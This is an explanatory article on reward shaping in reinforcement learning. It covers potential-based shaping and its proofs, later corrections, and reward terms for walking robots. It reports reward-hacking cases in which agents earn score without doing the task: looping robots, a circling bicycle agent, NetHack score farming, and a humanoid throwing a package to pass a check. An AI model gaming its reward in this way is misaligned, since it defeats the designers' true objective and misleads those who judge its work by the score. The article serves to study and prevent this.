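# Reward shaping in robots, self-driving cars and game agents, and the tests that find its loopholes

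## Why designers add extra rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. Engineers use it to teach robots to walk and grasp, to train driving software and to build programs that play video games. The score comes from a reward function, usually a short, hand-written piece of code, which is hard to get right. A reward given only for final success often comes too rarely for the program to learn from it. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for partial progress, a practice called reward shaping. These extra rewards can let a program learn a task it otherwise couldn't, but they can also make some useless behaviour score higher than completing the task.

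### Learning from reward

The learning program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has to learn the way back to its charging dock. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, which here consists of the robot's position on the floor and its battery level. (Real sensors often capture only part of the state, so the agent has to work from incomplete information.) The agent then chooses an action, such as moving one tile north, south, east or west. The environment responds with a new state and a number called the reward, which might be 1 when the robot touches the dock and 0 at every other step.

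A policy is the rule that picks an action from each observation. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and learning adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. An episode is one run from start to finish, ending when the robot docks or its battery runs out. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode.

The algorithm does not maximise the next reward. It maximises the return, which is the sum of rewards over the episode, and designers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

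$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at the tenth step adds about 0.91 to the return, and the same reward at the hundredth step adds 0.37. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the figures are 0.39 and 0.00003, so anything a hundred steps away has practically no influence on what the agent learns. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a drone that provides network coverage while its battery runs low. Hovering over a dense crowd of users earns more reward now, but leaving to recharge earns more over the whole mission. The agent will learn to recharge only if its discount factor is high enough.

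At the start the policy is close to random, and even later the agent has to keep trying actions whose value is uncertain, in case one of them is better. Many of these attempts fail, and as Bista points out, a drone cannot crash thousands of times in the real world, so most training takes place in simulation. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms on tabletop tasks for 50 million steps per run, with 2,048 copies of the simulator working in parallel. At twenty decisions a second, one physical arm would need about 29 days of continuous motion to collect the same experience.

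### When the reward almost never comes

Suppose the vacuum cleaner's battery allows ten moves, and only one sequence of moves leads to the dock. Each move has four options, so there are $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, and choosing moves at random finds the right one about once in a million tries. Each extra move multiplies the number of sequences by four, so a dock twenty moves away has about 1.1 trillion.

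Until the first success, every episode has a return of zero. The algorithm improves a policy by finding which actions led to higher returns, so while all the returns are equal it cannot tell which actions to favor, and the robot's thousandth episode is as random as its first. Real tasks are easier than this example in that many different trajectories usually reach the goal, but harder in that a robot arm chooses from a continuous range of motor commands at each step rather than from four.

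A sparse reward comes only at rare events such as success, while a dense reward comes at most steps. The reward for winning the dungeon game NetHack is very sparse. To win, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a maze of monsters and traps and carry it back to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that rewarding them alone gives no usable learning signal, as *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, explains. Researchers commonly train NetHack agents on the in-game score instead, which rises with monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended.

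Delay alone does not stop an agent from learning. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned only from the result of each game, which often came about two hundred moves after the opening. But unlike the vacuum cleaner, it had an opponent. It played against itself, so every game had a winner and a loser and ended with an informative reward.

When a reward arrives, the algorithm still has to work out which earlier actions earned it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Dharna and colleagues note that an agent playing the video game Pokémon Red may take tens of thousands of actions before it beats a gym leader and earns a badge. Walking out of a town into a forest earns no immediate reward, even though a badge hours later depends on it.

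A learning algorithm can also undervalue good actions because of penalties that later actions caused. Suppose a simulated robot walks well for ten seconds, falls, and thrashes on the floor for the rest of the episode, collecting penalties for wasted energy. The algorithm estimates each action's value from the rewards that follow it, so the thrashing lowers the estimates for the good steps. Designers often end the episode at the fall for this reason. More frequent rewards also help, because they shorten the time between an action and the evidence about it. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning environments, treats reward density as the factor that determines how severe the credit assignment problem is.

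Lee and colleagues compared sparse and dense rewards on 12 simulated tabletop tasks, such as picking up an object or inserting a peg. Agents trained on a sparse reward for success reached an average success rate of 0.17, while agents trained on hand-written dense rewards reached 0.74. The benchmark's makers had written the dense rewards specifically for these tasks, so the gap shows how much competent shaping can help, and other dense rewards may help less. On four harder tasks with a simulated humanoid, agents trained on the benchmark's dense rewards reached a success rate of only 0.08.

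### What a shaping term adds

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard formulation. To guide learning, the designer adds a shaping term $F$ to the task's reward $R$ and trains the agent on $R + F$. The designer still judges the agent's performance on $R$ alone, since $F$ does not measure the desired outcome. Bahrpeyma traces the idea to B. F. Skinner's work on conditioning in the 1930s. Animal trainers still work this way when they reward rough approximations of a trick before the animal can perform all of it.

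For the vacuum cleaner, $R$ is the reward of 1 for docking, and $F$ could be 0.1 for every move that brings the robot closer to the dock. A random first move now has a one in four chance of earning a reward, so returns differ between episodes from the start. If the agent systematically tried each of the four moves at each of the ten positions, it could know the route after 40 trials instead of a million.

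It helps to keep three things apart here.

- The **true objective** is what the designers want achieved, whether or not anyone has written it as a formula. The owner of the vacuum cleaner wants it charged by morning, without scratched furniture.
- The **proxy reward** is the reward the agent actually trains on, standing in for the true objective. With shaping, that is the whole sum $R + F$.
- The **shaping term** is the added part, $F$.

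The reward that remains after removing $F$ may not be the true objective. Lee and colleagues describe a humanoid that was supposed to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. The benchmark's success check tested only whether the task's goal had been reached. The humanoid, trained on a reward written by a language model, threw the package to the target. It passed the check without following most of the instruction.

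Shaping is one of several ways to get learning started. Designers can also have the agent imitate recorded demonstrations, train it on easy versions of the task before harder ones (a curriculum), or start from a policy that already partly works. Some add an intrinsic reward, a bonus for novelty or surprise that the algorithm computes from the agent's own experience.

### Reward hacking

Now suppose the vacuum cleaner has a bigger battery, enough for 200 moves, and the reward is unchanged. The direct route takes ten moves and earns 10 × 0.1 for progress plus 1 for docking, a total of 2, and then the episode ends. A robot that steps towards the dock and back again until the battery dies collects 0.1 on every other move, a total of 10. Discounting at 0.99 narrows the gap to about 4.4 against 1.9. A good learning algorithm will therefore tend to find this back-and-forth movement, and the better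 it is at maximising return, the less reason there is to expect it to dock instead.

This is reward hacking, which Dharna and colleagues define as an agent's discovery of an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. A behaviour counts as hacking when it earns a high reward but fails the true objective. Formal definitions compare the return under the given reward with the return under the true objective. In 2016 AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, made moves that no expert had foreseen, but these were not hacking because they won games, which was the true objective. The term also doesn't imply intent. The shuffling robot has no notion of cheating, and its policy is the one with the higher return.

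Dharna and colleagues sort the cases into two overlapping groups. In the first, the reward itself is flawed. The agent stays within the rules of the environment and scores well, but the scoring does not match the goal. The shuffle belongs here, since the designer rewarded approach but forgot to penalize retreat. In the second, the reward is reasonable but the environment has a gap, such as a bug, an omission, or an assumed constraint that nobody programmed. Suppose the reward is a plain 1 for touching the dock, but the simulator's collision code fails at one corner of the hallway. The robot learns to reach the dock by driving through the wall, a policy that would leave it pushing against the wall in a real flat.

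The natural repair also differs: designers change a flawed reward, but they close a gap in the environment by fixing a bug or adding an explicit constraint. The boundary is still fuzzy, because the reward and the environment define the task together. The shaping term that failed with 200 moves was harmless with ten, when shuffling could earn at most 0.5 and docking earned 2. A designer could stop the shuffle by subtracting 0.1 for each retreat or by going back to short episodes. Similarly, better collision code or a large enough penalty for touching walls would deal with the hole in the wall. Dharna and colleagues had the same difficulty when they sorted their own anecdotes. In one, agents learning to fight battles in StarCraft II left the area in which they had control, and the game's built-in AI took over their units and fought competently for them. The researchers changed the boundary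 logic, so the case was classed as an environment problem. If they had penalised the handover instead, it would have been classed as a reward problem.

Many of these cases are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." When people play NetHack to win, a high score is decent evidence of progress, because most of what raises it happens on the way down through the dungeon. Training an agent on the score favours any behaviour that raises it, including behaviour that no one playing to win would bother with. In a 2021 NetHack competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over. The best-known case of this kind is a boat-racing agent that circled for points instead of finishing the course.

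Shaping increases this risk because every added term is another quantity that can diverge from the goal. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), discussing language models, describes each added term as another surface for the policy to exploit, and argues that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they leave fewer degrees of freedom. A 1999 theorem identifies one form of shaping term that leaves the best policies unchanged, but it does not cover every term that designers want to use. Leaving out shaping does not fully remove the risk, since the StarCraft agents that handed their battles to the built-in AI had trained without any shaping terms.

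## Potential-based shaping and the limits of its guarantee

Researchers worked out when a shaping term is safe only after several plausible ones had failed. In the best-known failure, described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), an agent had to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. At first, the agent earned a reward for riding towards the goal and received no penalty for riding away from it. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting rewards on about half of each lap and losing none on the other half. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's explanation: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function."

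In the 1999 paper that founded the theory, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell cited the bicycle and a soccer agent. Possession matters in soccer, so the agent's designers had rewarded it for touching the ball. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the agent "vibrates" against the ball, touching it continually, and never tries to score. A designer could shrink the bonus until a goal is worth more than any amount of touching, but the lecturers warn that the right size is hard to find.

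*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) reproduced the bicycle problem on a 20-by-20 grid. The agent started in the top left corner, the goal was in the bottom right corner, and every move right or down earned a bonus of 1. Over 100 episodes the agent got worse at reaching the goal, because it learned that it could reverse a move without penalty and then repeat it for another bonus.

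### The theorem and its proof

All of these agents found a cycle, a sequence of moves that leads back to where it began and earns a profit each time. Ng, Harada and Russell removed the profit by giving every state $s$ a score, its potential $\Phi(s)$, and paying the agent for changes in the score. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, the shaping term is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

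where $\gamma$ is the discount factor from the agent's own return. Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns a reward, and moving back usually costs one. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this with direct shaping, which pays the agent $\Phi$ itself at each step. Direct shaping rewards the agent for being in a good state, while the potential-based form rewards it for getting to a better one.

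The theorem is that this term leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks, as long as it is bounded. This property is called policy invariance. To prove it, write out the discounted shaping rewards along any trajectory $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots$$

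The $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the first bracket cancels the $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the second, $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$ cancels in the same way, and so on down the line. After $T$ steps only the two ends remain:

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the task goes on forever, $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero, and so does the term it multiplies. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on where the agent started, so it adds the same constant to every policy's return and leaves their ranking unchanged.

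Let $Q(s,a)$ be the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows a given policy. Because the sum can start at any state, shaping changes this return to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. This subtracts the same amount from every action in that state, so the best action stays the best. Klassen points out that the identity holds for every policy, including poor ones. A policy whose return is 0.2 below the best under the shaped reward is therefore also 0.2 below the best under the original reward.

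The 1999 paper also proved a converse, but in Bahrpeyma's formulation, the potential-based form is necessary only if the designer assumes nothing about the environment or the task reward. Suppose two routes of equal length lead from A to B. Potential-based shaping must add the same discounted total to both, because the potentials of the states in between cancel out. If some other bonus adds 1 more to the first route, it reverses the agent's choice in an environment where the task reward favours the second route by 0.5. A bonus that is not potential-based may still be harmless in a particular environment. For example, the vacuum cleaner's reward for approaching its dock was not potential-based, but it did no damage while the battery lasted only ten moves.

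### A worked example

Suppose an agent starts two steps from a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. A designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step toward the goal but no penalty for stepping back.

Walking straight to the goal earns 1 for the first step and 1 + 3 for the second, which the discount reduces to 3.6, for a total of 4.6. Stepping closer and back forever earns 1 on every other step, for a total of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.26, so the best policy under this reward never reaches the goal.

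Now let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, so $\Phi$ is −2 at the start, −1 one step away and 0 at the goal. The first step closer earns 0.9 × (−1) − (−2) = 1.1. The step onto the goal earns 0 − (−1) = 1, which counts as 0.9 after discounting, so the shaping rewards for reaching the goal total 2.0. Stepping back from one step away earns 0.9 × (−2) − (−1) = −0.8. One round trip earns 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.38, and repeating it forever also earns a discounted total of 2.0.

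| Behaviour | Discounted goal reward | Total with the plain bonus | Total with potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 2.7 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Step back and forth forever | 0 | 5.26 | 2.0 |

The agent that steps back and forth still collects shaping rewards. As Bahrpeyma notes, the theorem ensures only that no policy can raise its total by looping, although people sometimes say that a cycle earns nothing under potential-based shaping. Even an agent that stands still at the start earns 0.9 × (−2) − (−2) = 0.2 per step, which adds up to the same discounted total of 2.0 over an endless episode.

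### Shaping as a first guess

The theorem allows any potential, so designers still have to choose a good one. Ng, Harada and Russell suggested approximating the optimal value function $V^*(s)$, the return the best policy would earn from each state. Klassen describes their test on a grid where each step cost 1 and a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated the value of a state as minus its distance to the goal divided by 0.8, since an agent heading for the goal gains roughly 0.8 squares per move. In a harder version, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag. Such potentials sped up learning considerably on these grids. Designers have since taken potentials from demonstrations, formal task descriptions and, more recently, vision-language models.

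Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explained what the potential does to the learner. The proof concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimate of $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry for the action just taken by a fraction of the error

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

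where $r$ is the reward received. Wiewiora compared two learners. One starts from an ordinary table and receives shaping rewards. The other receives no shaping rewards, but its designer has added $\Phi(s)$ to every entry of its table at the start. For the first learner, shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to $r$. For the second, $\Phi(s')$ is part of every entry in the maximum and $\Phi(s)$ is part of the entry being subtracted, so the error contains exactly the same two terms. Given the same experience, both tables change by the same amounts at every step. The tables always differ by $\Phi(s)$, but that offset is equal for all actions in a state, so any rule that chooses actions by comparing their estimates will behave identically for both learners.

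A potential is therefore a first guess about the value of each state, which experience gradually overwrites. For small problems, Wiewiora recommended writing the guess into the value table instead of changing the reward. The equivalence also shows how a bad potential does harm. If the initial estimates are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the size of the problem to find the goal even once, because it keeps choosing the first action that seems better than the rest. If they are too high, trying an action lowers its estimate and makes untried actions look better, so the agent explores systematically. In a deterministic environment, it then reaches the goal in polynomial time.

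### Episodes that end and potentials that change

The proof above is for an agent that runs forever. If an episode ends after $T$ steps, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ is left over, and it can differ between policies that end in different states. Marek Grześ showed in 2017 that this term can change which policy is best, and that setting the potential of every terminal state to zero prevents this.

Suppose the worked example also has a stairwell one step from the start, where the episode ends with no reward. If a potential learned from data assigns the stairwell a score of 4, falling in earns 0.9 × 4 + 2 = 5.6, more than the 4.7 for reaching the goal. If the stairwell's potential is zero, falling in earns only 2.0. Bahrpeyma warns that a learned potential will not be zero at terminal states by itself, so the programmer has to set it to zero there.

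The potential must also be zero in the last state before a time limit cuts an episode off, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. They also show why adding the same constant $c$ to every reward can be unsafe. In an endless task the constant is harmless, because it equals the shaping term from a potential of $c/(\gamma-1)$ in every state. In a task that ends, that potential would have to drop to zero in terminal states, and a plain constant does not include this correction. An agent that receives a small reward for every step it survives may then prefer staying alive to finishing the task.

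Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that change while the agent is learning. The shaping term becomes

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s).$$

The program scores each state with the potential as it stands when the agent arrives, and uses that same score when the agent leaves. The terms then cancel as before and leave $-\Phi_0(s_0)$. In games with several learning agents, shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial values does not hold when the potential changes.

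The theorem limits what the potential may depend on. Bahrpeyma explains that if the potential follows a fixed schedule, treating time as part of the state is enough. If it depends on the learner's own network or stored experience, the theorem applies only to an enlarged problem whose state also includes that network or experience, and invariance there does not establish invariance in the original problem.

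### Attempts to make any bonus safe

Advice often comes as a rule about actions, which is awkward to express as a score for states. In 2003 Wiewiora and two co-authors extended potentials to pairs of states and actions, $\Phi(s,a)$. The term left over after the potentials cancel then depends on the action, so the agent must add $\Phi(s,a)$ back to its estimates before it compares them. Harutyunyan and colleagues noticed that these potentials can also cancel the advice itself. Suppose an expert encourages the same action in two states by giving both pairs a potential of 1. If the action leads from one state to the other, the encouragement disappears because the difference in potential is zero (ignoring discounting).

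They proposed to convert any bonus $R^\dagger$ into potential form automatically. While the agent learns its task, a second estimate $\Phi$ learns the value of the bonus with its sign reversed. Once this estimate has settled, it satisfies, on average,

$$\Phi(s,a) = -R^\dagger(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s',a'),$$

where $a'$ is the agent's next action. Rearranged, this is $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a) = R^\dagger(s,a)$, so the shaping term reproduces the bonus that the expert asked for. They argued that if $\Phi$ starts at zero, no correction is needed when the agent chooses actions, and the best policies are safe. On the grid where the plain bonus had trapped the agent in a loop, the converted bonus sped up learning.

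In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed that this argument was wrong and that the method can change the best policy. The mistake is in where the sum begins. When an agent compares actions at time $t$, the shaping rewards from then on add up to $-\Phi_t(s,a)$, using the current estimate, which is no longer zero and differs between actions. Since $\Phi$ has been trained on the negative of the bonus, the agent compares actions by task reward plus future bonus, just as it would with the plain bonus. The original experiments used only good advice, such as rewarding moves right and down when the goal was to the lower right, so they could not show what misleading advice would do.

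Behboudian and colleagues then added the missing correction. This made the method policy invariant, but good advice no longer helped the agent learn faster. They then proposed policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which keeps the advice out of the reward and uses it to bias the agent's choice of actions early in training. The bias fades to zero. In their experiments, agents trained with PIES learned faster with good advice and still reached the best policy when the advice was bad.

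Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested these ideas on a much harder problem, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Points are so rare that agents usually need an intrinsic reward to find any. They used random network distillation, which gives agents a bonus for unfamiliar observations. This bonus depends on everything the agent has seen before, so it is not naturally potential-based, and agents are known to pursue it even when this lowers their score.

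In one earlier conversion, the agent collects the bonus throughout the episode and loses it all at the last step. Because of discounting, the final deduction must be about $1/\gamma^{N}$ times the sum it cancels, where $N$ is the number of steps in the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a thousand steps, that factor is roughly 23,000. Agents trained with this method never scored a point. Taking each bonus back after a short delay worked better, but not as well as using the bonus with no correction. Forbes and colleagues also adapted PIES by fading the bonus itself to zero halfway through training. The agent did well at first, got worse as the bonus approached zero, and did not recover.

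ADOPS allows the total bonus to depend on the agent's actions. It estimates future game reward and future bonus separately, and adjusts the bonus only when the bonus would change how actions compare. If an action is worse than the current policy by game reward alone, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action is also worse overall. If the action is at least as good, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary to keep the action at least as good overall.

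This preserves the best policies without the potential-based form, and it needs no deduction at the end of the episode. However, the proof assumes accurate value estimates and a learning algorithm that does not settle on a policy that a tiny change would clearly improve. Estimates are poor early in training, so the researchers also tried a version that phases in the correction gradually. Over 20 runs, this version scored higher than the uncorrected bonus, with a p-value of 0.038. This is modest evidence from one game, but none of the earlier corrections they tested beat the uncorrected bonus.

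### Using the agent's own estimates

The ideal potential is the optimal value function, which nobody has before training. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, replaced it with the agent's current estimate $V$, multiplied by a constant $\eta$:

$$\Phi(s) = \eta\,V(s).$$

The potential improves as the agent learns, requires no knowledge of the task, and can be added by changing one line of code. For problems small enough to store in a table, learning provably converges if $\eta$ lies between −1 and $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$. The final estimates equal the unshaped ones minus $\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}V^*(s)$. This amount is the same for every action in a state, so the best policy does not change.

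They then tested the method with a neural network on 40 Atari games, running each setting five times for 10 million steps. With the best setting for each game, scores rose by more than 10% in 21 games and more than doubled in five of them, but fell in six. The aggregate score rose from 45% to 60% of human level. Choosing the best of six values of $\eta$ separately for each game inflates these results, since some of the differences between settings are due to chance.

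The convergence proof does not cover the Atari experiments. They used a discount factor of 0.99, which limits $\eta$ to about 0.005 under the proof. The smallest positive value tested was 0.5, and the best overall was around 2, about 400 times the limit. Even with tabular learning on a small grid, the best setting was roughly three times the proven maximum. The safe range is therefore probably wider than the proof establishes, but no theorem guarantees convergence for the settings that helped most.

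### Scaling and shifting the potential

Adding a constant to the potential or doubling it does not change the best policies, as long as the potential of terminal states stays at zero. But Müller and Kudenko showed that these changes can determine whether an agent learns anything within its training budget.

They analyse what happens the first time an agent tries an action. If all the agent's estimates start at the same value $Q_0$, the estimate for that action rises when the total reward $R + F$ is above $(1-\gamma)Q_0$ and falls when it is below. An agent that prefers the highest estimate will then repeat the action if its estimate rose and avoid it if its estimate fell. Shaping therefore guides the agent well when steps towards the goal give a total reward above this threshold and steps away give one below it.

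Even with the ideal potential, $\Phi = V^*$, an agent can learn slowly if its initial value estimates are poorly chosen. On a 25-by-25 grid, this potential gave every best action a shaped reward of exactly zero and every other action a negative one. Agents whose estimates started at 1 or −1 had not found a good policy after 100,000 steps. Those that started at 0 learned quickly but then went through a long period of instability, which starting at 0.01 removed. When estimates start at 1, every action the agent tries looks worse than the untried ones, so it has to try them all, often several times. When they start at −1, a wrong action can look like an improvement, so the agent may repeat it.

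Multiplying the potential by a larger number does not solve the problem, because the goal reward limits how large the potential can be. The reward for entering the goal from state $s$ is the goal reward minus $\Phi(s)$. If the goal reward is 1 and the state next to the goal has a potential of 5, the reward for the final step is −4, and the agent initially learns to avoid that step. The potential also has a lower limit, because ending the episode anywhere else should look bad to the agent. When the goal reward is 1, all other rewards are 0 and the estimates start at zero, the potential has to stay between 0 and 1.

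Shifting the potential works better. Adding $b/(\gamma-1)$ to the potential of every non-terminal state raises the reward for every ordinary step by exactly $b$. The designer can choose $b$ to cancel both the constant reward per step and the effect of the starting estimates:

$$b = (1-\gamma)Q_0 - R.$$

Müller and Kudenko tried three starting values and several shifts on a grid where only the goal gave a reward. For each starting value, only the shift given by this formula led to the best policy within 250,000 steps.

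The shift can mislead agents by rewarding the end of an episode. Terminal states must keep a potential of zero, so entering one earns an extra $b/(1-\gamma)$. On a version of the grid where every step gave a reward of −1 and the discount factor was 0.95, the recommended shift was 1 for estimates starting at zero, so any ending, including running out of time, earned an extra 20. Some agents learned quickly, while others kept returning to the spot where the time limit had once cut them off. With unlimited training, these agents would eventually have found the goal, as the theorem guarantees, but they did not find it in the training they were given.

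Müller and Kudenko also tested shifts with neural networks, whose starting estimates are harder to control. In Mountain Car, an agent must rock a car back and forth to get out of a valley, and it receives a reward of −1 per step. The agent solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and the predicted value of 1 gave the best results. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole and receives a reward of 1 per step. Shifts of zero or below led to faster learning than no shaping, while positive shifts led to almost complete failure. The exact size of the shift mattered much less in Cart Pole than the formula suggests.

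A smooth potential can also reward steps away from the goal or penalize steps toward it, and shifting the potential cannot fully prevent this. If the potential is again minus the distance to the goal, with a discount factor of 0.9, an agent 20 steps away earns 0.9 × (−21) + 20 = 1.1 for stepping back and 2.9 for stepping forward. The ranking is correct, but an agent whose estimates start at zero and that happens to step back first tends to do it again, because the reward was positive. With positive potentials, small improvements earn a penalty instead. Müller and Kudenko reduced the effect by making the potential grow exponentially, so that even a small improvement changes it by a large proportion.

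### What the guarantee leaves out

Policy invariance concerns the best policies, and a training run may stop long before it reaches one. The theorem does not predict how fast an agent learns or how it behaves along the way. Bahrpeyma describes separate work on learning speed by Adam Laud and Gerald DeJong, who measured the benefit of shaping by the number of decisions between an action and the next informative reward. When that number is small, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the problem rather than the size of the whole problem. Results like this cover particular constructions, so a designer usually has to test a new potential.

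Small differences between the formula and the code can also break the cancellation. A natural shortcut is to leave out the discount factor and use the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. This adds $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$ to the correct term at every step, which directly rewards the agent for staying in states with a high potential.

Many training programs rescale or clip rewards to keep learning stable. Dividing every reward by the same fixed number is harmless, but clipping can again let an agent gain reward by repeating a cycle. Suppose a robot climbs a slope in five steps, gaining 1 in potential with each step, and then loses all 5 by falling off. If the program limits every reward to between −1 and 1, the robot loses only 1 for the fall and gains about 4 from each climb and fall. Rescaling by a running average can cause similar trouble, because the program may divide a gain and the loss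 that should cancel it by different numbers.

Many deep reinforcement learning algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. This causes a problem when the potential changes during training, because a stored step may have been recorded under an older version. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of handling this. If the program keeps the old score for the state the agent left and computes a new one for the state it entered, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee is lost. Computing both scores with the current potential restores the cancellation, but the agent's reward then changes slightly after every update. Existing theorems do not establish how a neural network learns under those conditions.

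Even when implemented perfectly, potential-based shaping preserves only the best policy for the task reward that the designer wrote. If an agent trains on NetHack's in-game score and the best way to raise it is to kill monsters on the early levels, that policy remains the best after a potential is added. Similarly, if a bug in the simulator's collision code lets an agent drive through a wall, and that is the shortest way to the dock, doing so is the best policy with or without shaping. A potential based on distance may even help the agent find the bug sooner.

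Designers also add some terms because they want a different policy. An engineer who penalises a walking robot for wasting energy or jerking its joints wants it to walk differently from a robot rewarded for speed alone. Potential-based shaping cannot express that preference, because its effect on which gait is best cancels out.

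## Weighted reward terms in robot control

The reward for a walking robot is usually a weighted sum of eight to twenty terms. A few measure whether the robot goes where its operator sends it. The others measure whether it stays upright, moves smoothly, and avoids dragging its feet or straining its motors. This second group is meant to change which gait earns the most reward, so the gait the robot learns depends on the relative weights.

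### A reward for a four-legged robot

Many current rewards descend from the one that Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used to train the four-legged robot ANYmal. They ran thousands of simulated copies in parallel, and a policy learned to cross slopes, stairs and obstacles in under 20 minutes. The main term compares the robot's horizontal velocity $v$ with the commanded velocity $v^*$:

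$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v^* - v\rVert^2}{0.25}\right).$$

A robot moving exactly as commanded earns 1. With an error of 0.25 metres per second it earns 0.78, with 0.5 it earns 0.37, and with 1 it earns 0.02. The exponential keeps the term between 0 and 1, so one violent stumble cannot dominate the rest of the reward. However, the curve is almost flat where errors are large, so a robot far from the right speed gets little guidance. A robot can also ignore slow commands and still earn a high reward. If the command is 0.3 metres per second, standing still earns 0.70.

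A similar term with half the weight covers the turning rate. Penalties on vertical velocity and on rolling and pitching keep the body from bouncing and rocking, and a penalty on squared joint torques discourages wasted effort. The size of a weight means little without the units of the quantity it multiplies. The torque weight is only 0.00002, but if each of the robot's 12 joints applies 40 newton-metres, the squared torques add up to 19,200 and the penalty is 0.38, more than a third of the most the robot can earn for its speed.

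The policy sets target positions for the joints 50 times a second, and an action-rate penalty discourages changes in those targets. Without this penalty, a policy can switch the targets back and forth at every step, which is harder on a real motor than on a simulated one. Smaller penalties discourage fast joint motion and knocking the knees or shins against obstacles.

The last term, foot air time, adds $t_{\text{air}} - 0.5$ for each foot, where $t_{\text{air}}$ is the number of seconds the foot spends off the ground. Before weighting, a step of 0.7 seconds earns 0.2 and a step of 0.2 seconds loses 0.3, which discourages quick, shuffling steps. The episode ends if the robot's body touches the ground.

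These nine terms did not fully determine how the robot walked. The policies always produced a trot, but they often dragged a leg or held the body unreasonably high or low. Rudin and colleagues had to retune the weights before they could use a policy on the physical robot. The reward worked unchanged on two other versions of ANYmal. For a smaller four-legged robot, the researchers had to lower the torque penalty, and the two-legged robot Cassie learned to walk only after they added a reward for standing on one foot.

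### A reward for a humanoid

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk using a reward with 19 terms. The table lists the main ones. The function $G_\sigma(e) = \exp(-e^2/2\sigma^2)$ is a bell curve that equals 1 when the error $e$ is zero.

| Term | Expression | Weight | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
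| Forward speed | $G(v_x - v_x^*)$ | 1, rising to 3 | Standing still, wrong speed |
| Straight line | $G(\text{sideways drift}) \times G(\text{heading drift})$ | 1.5, rising to 3 | Veering off course |
| Foot clearance | Error in foot height × foot speed | −2 | Dragging or over-lifting the feet |
| Foot slip | Squared speed and spin of a foot on the ground | −1 | Skating |
| Arm and leg posture | Mean squared distance from a reference pose | −1 and −0.7 | Flailing arms, odd leg positions |
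| Upright | $G_{0.15}(\text{tilt})$ | 1.8 | Leaning |
| Body height | $G_{0.05}(z - 0.793)$ | 1 | Walking in a crouch |
| Alive | 1 | 0.05 | Ending the episode early |
| Action rate | $\lVert a_t - a_{t-1}\rVert^2$ | −0.15 | Jerky commands |
| Joint limits | Violation of a soft limit | −0.5 | Pushing joints against their stops |

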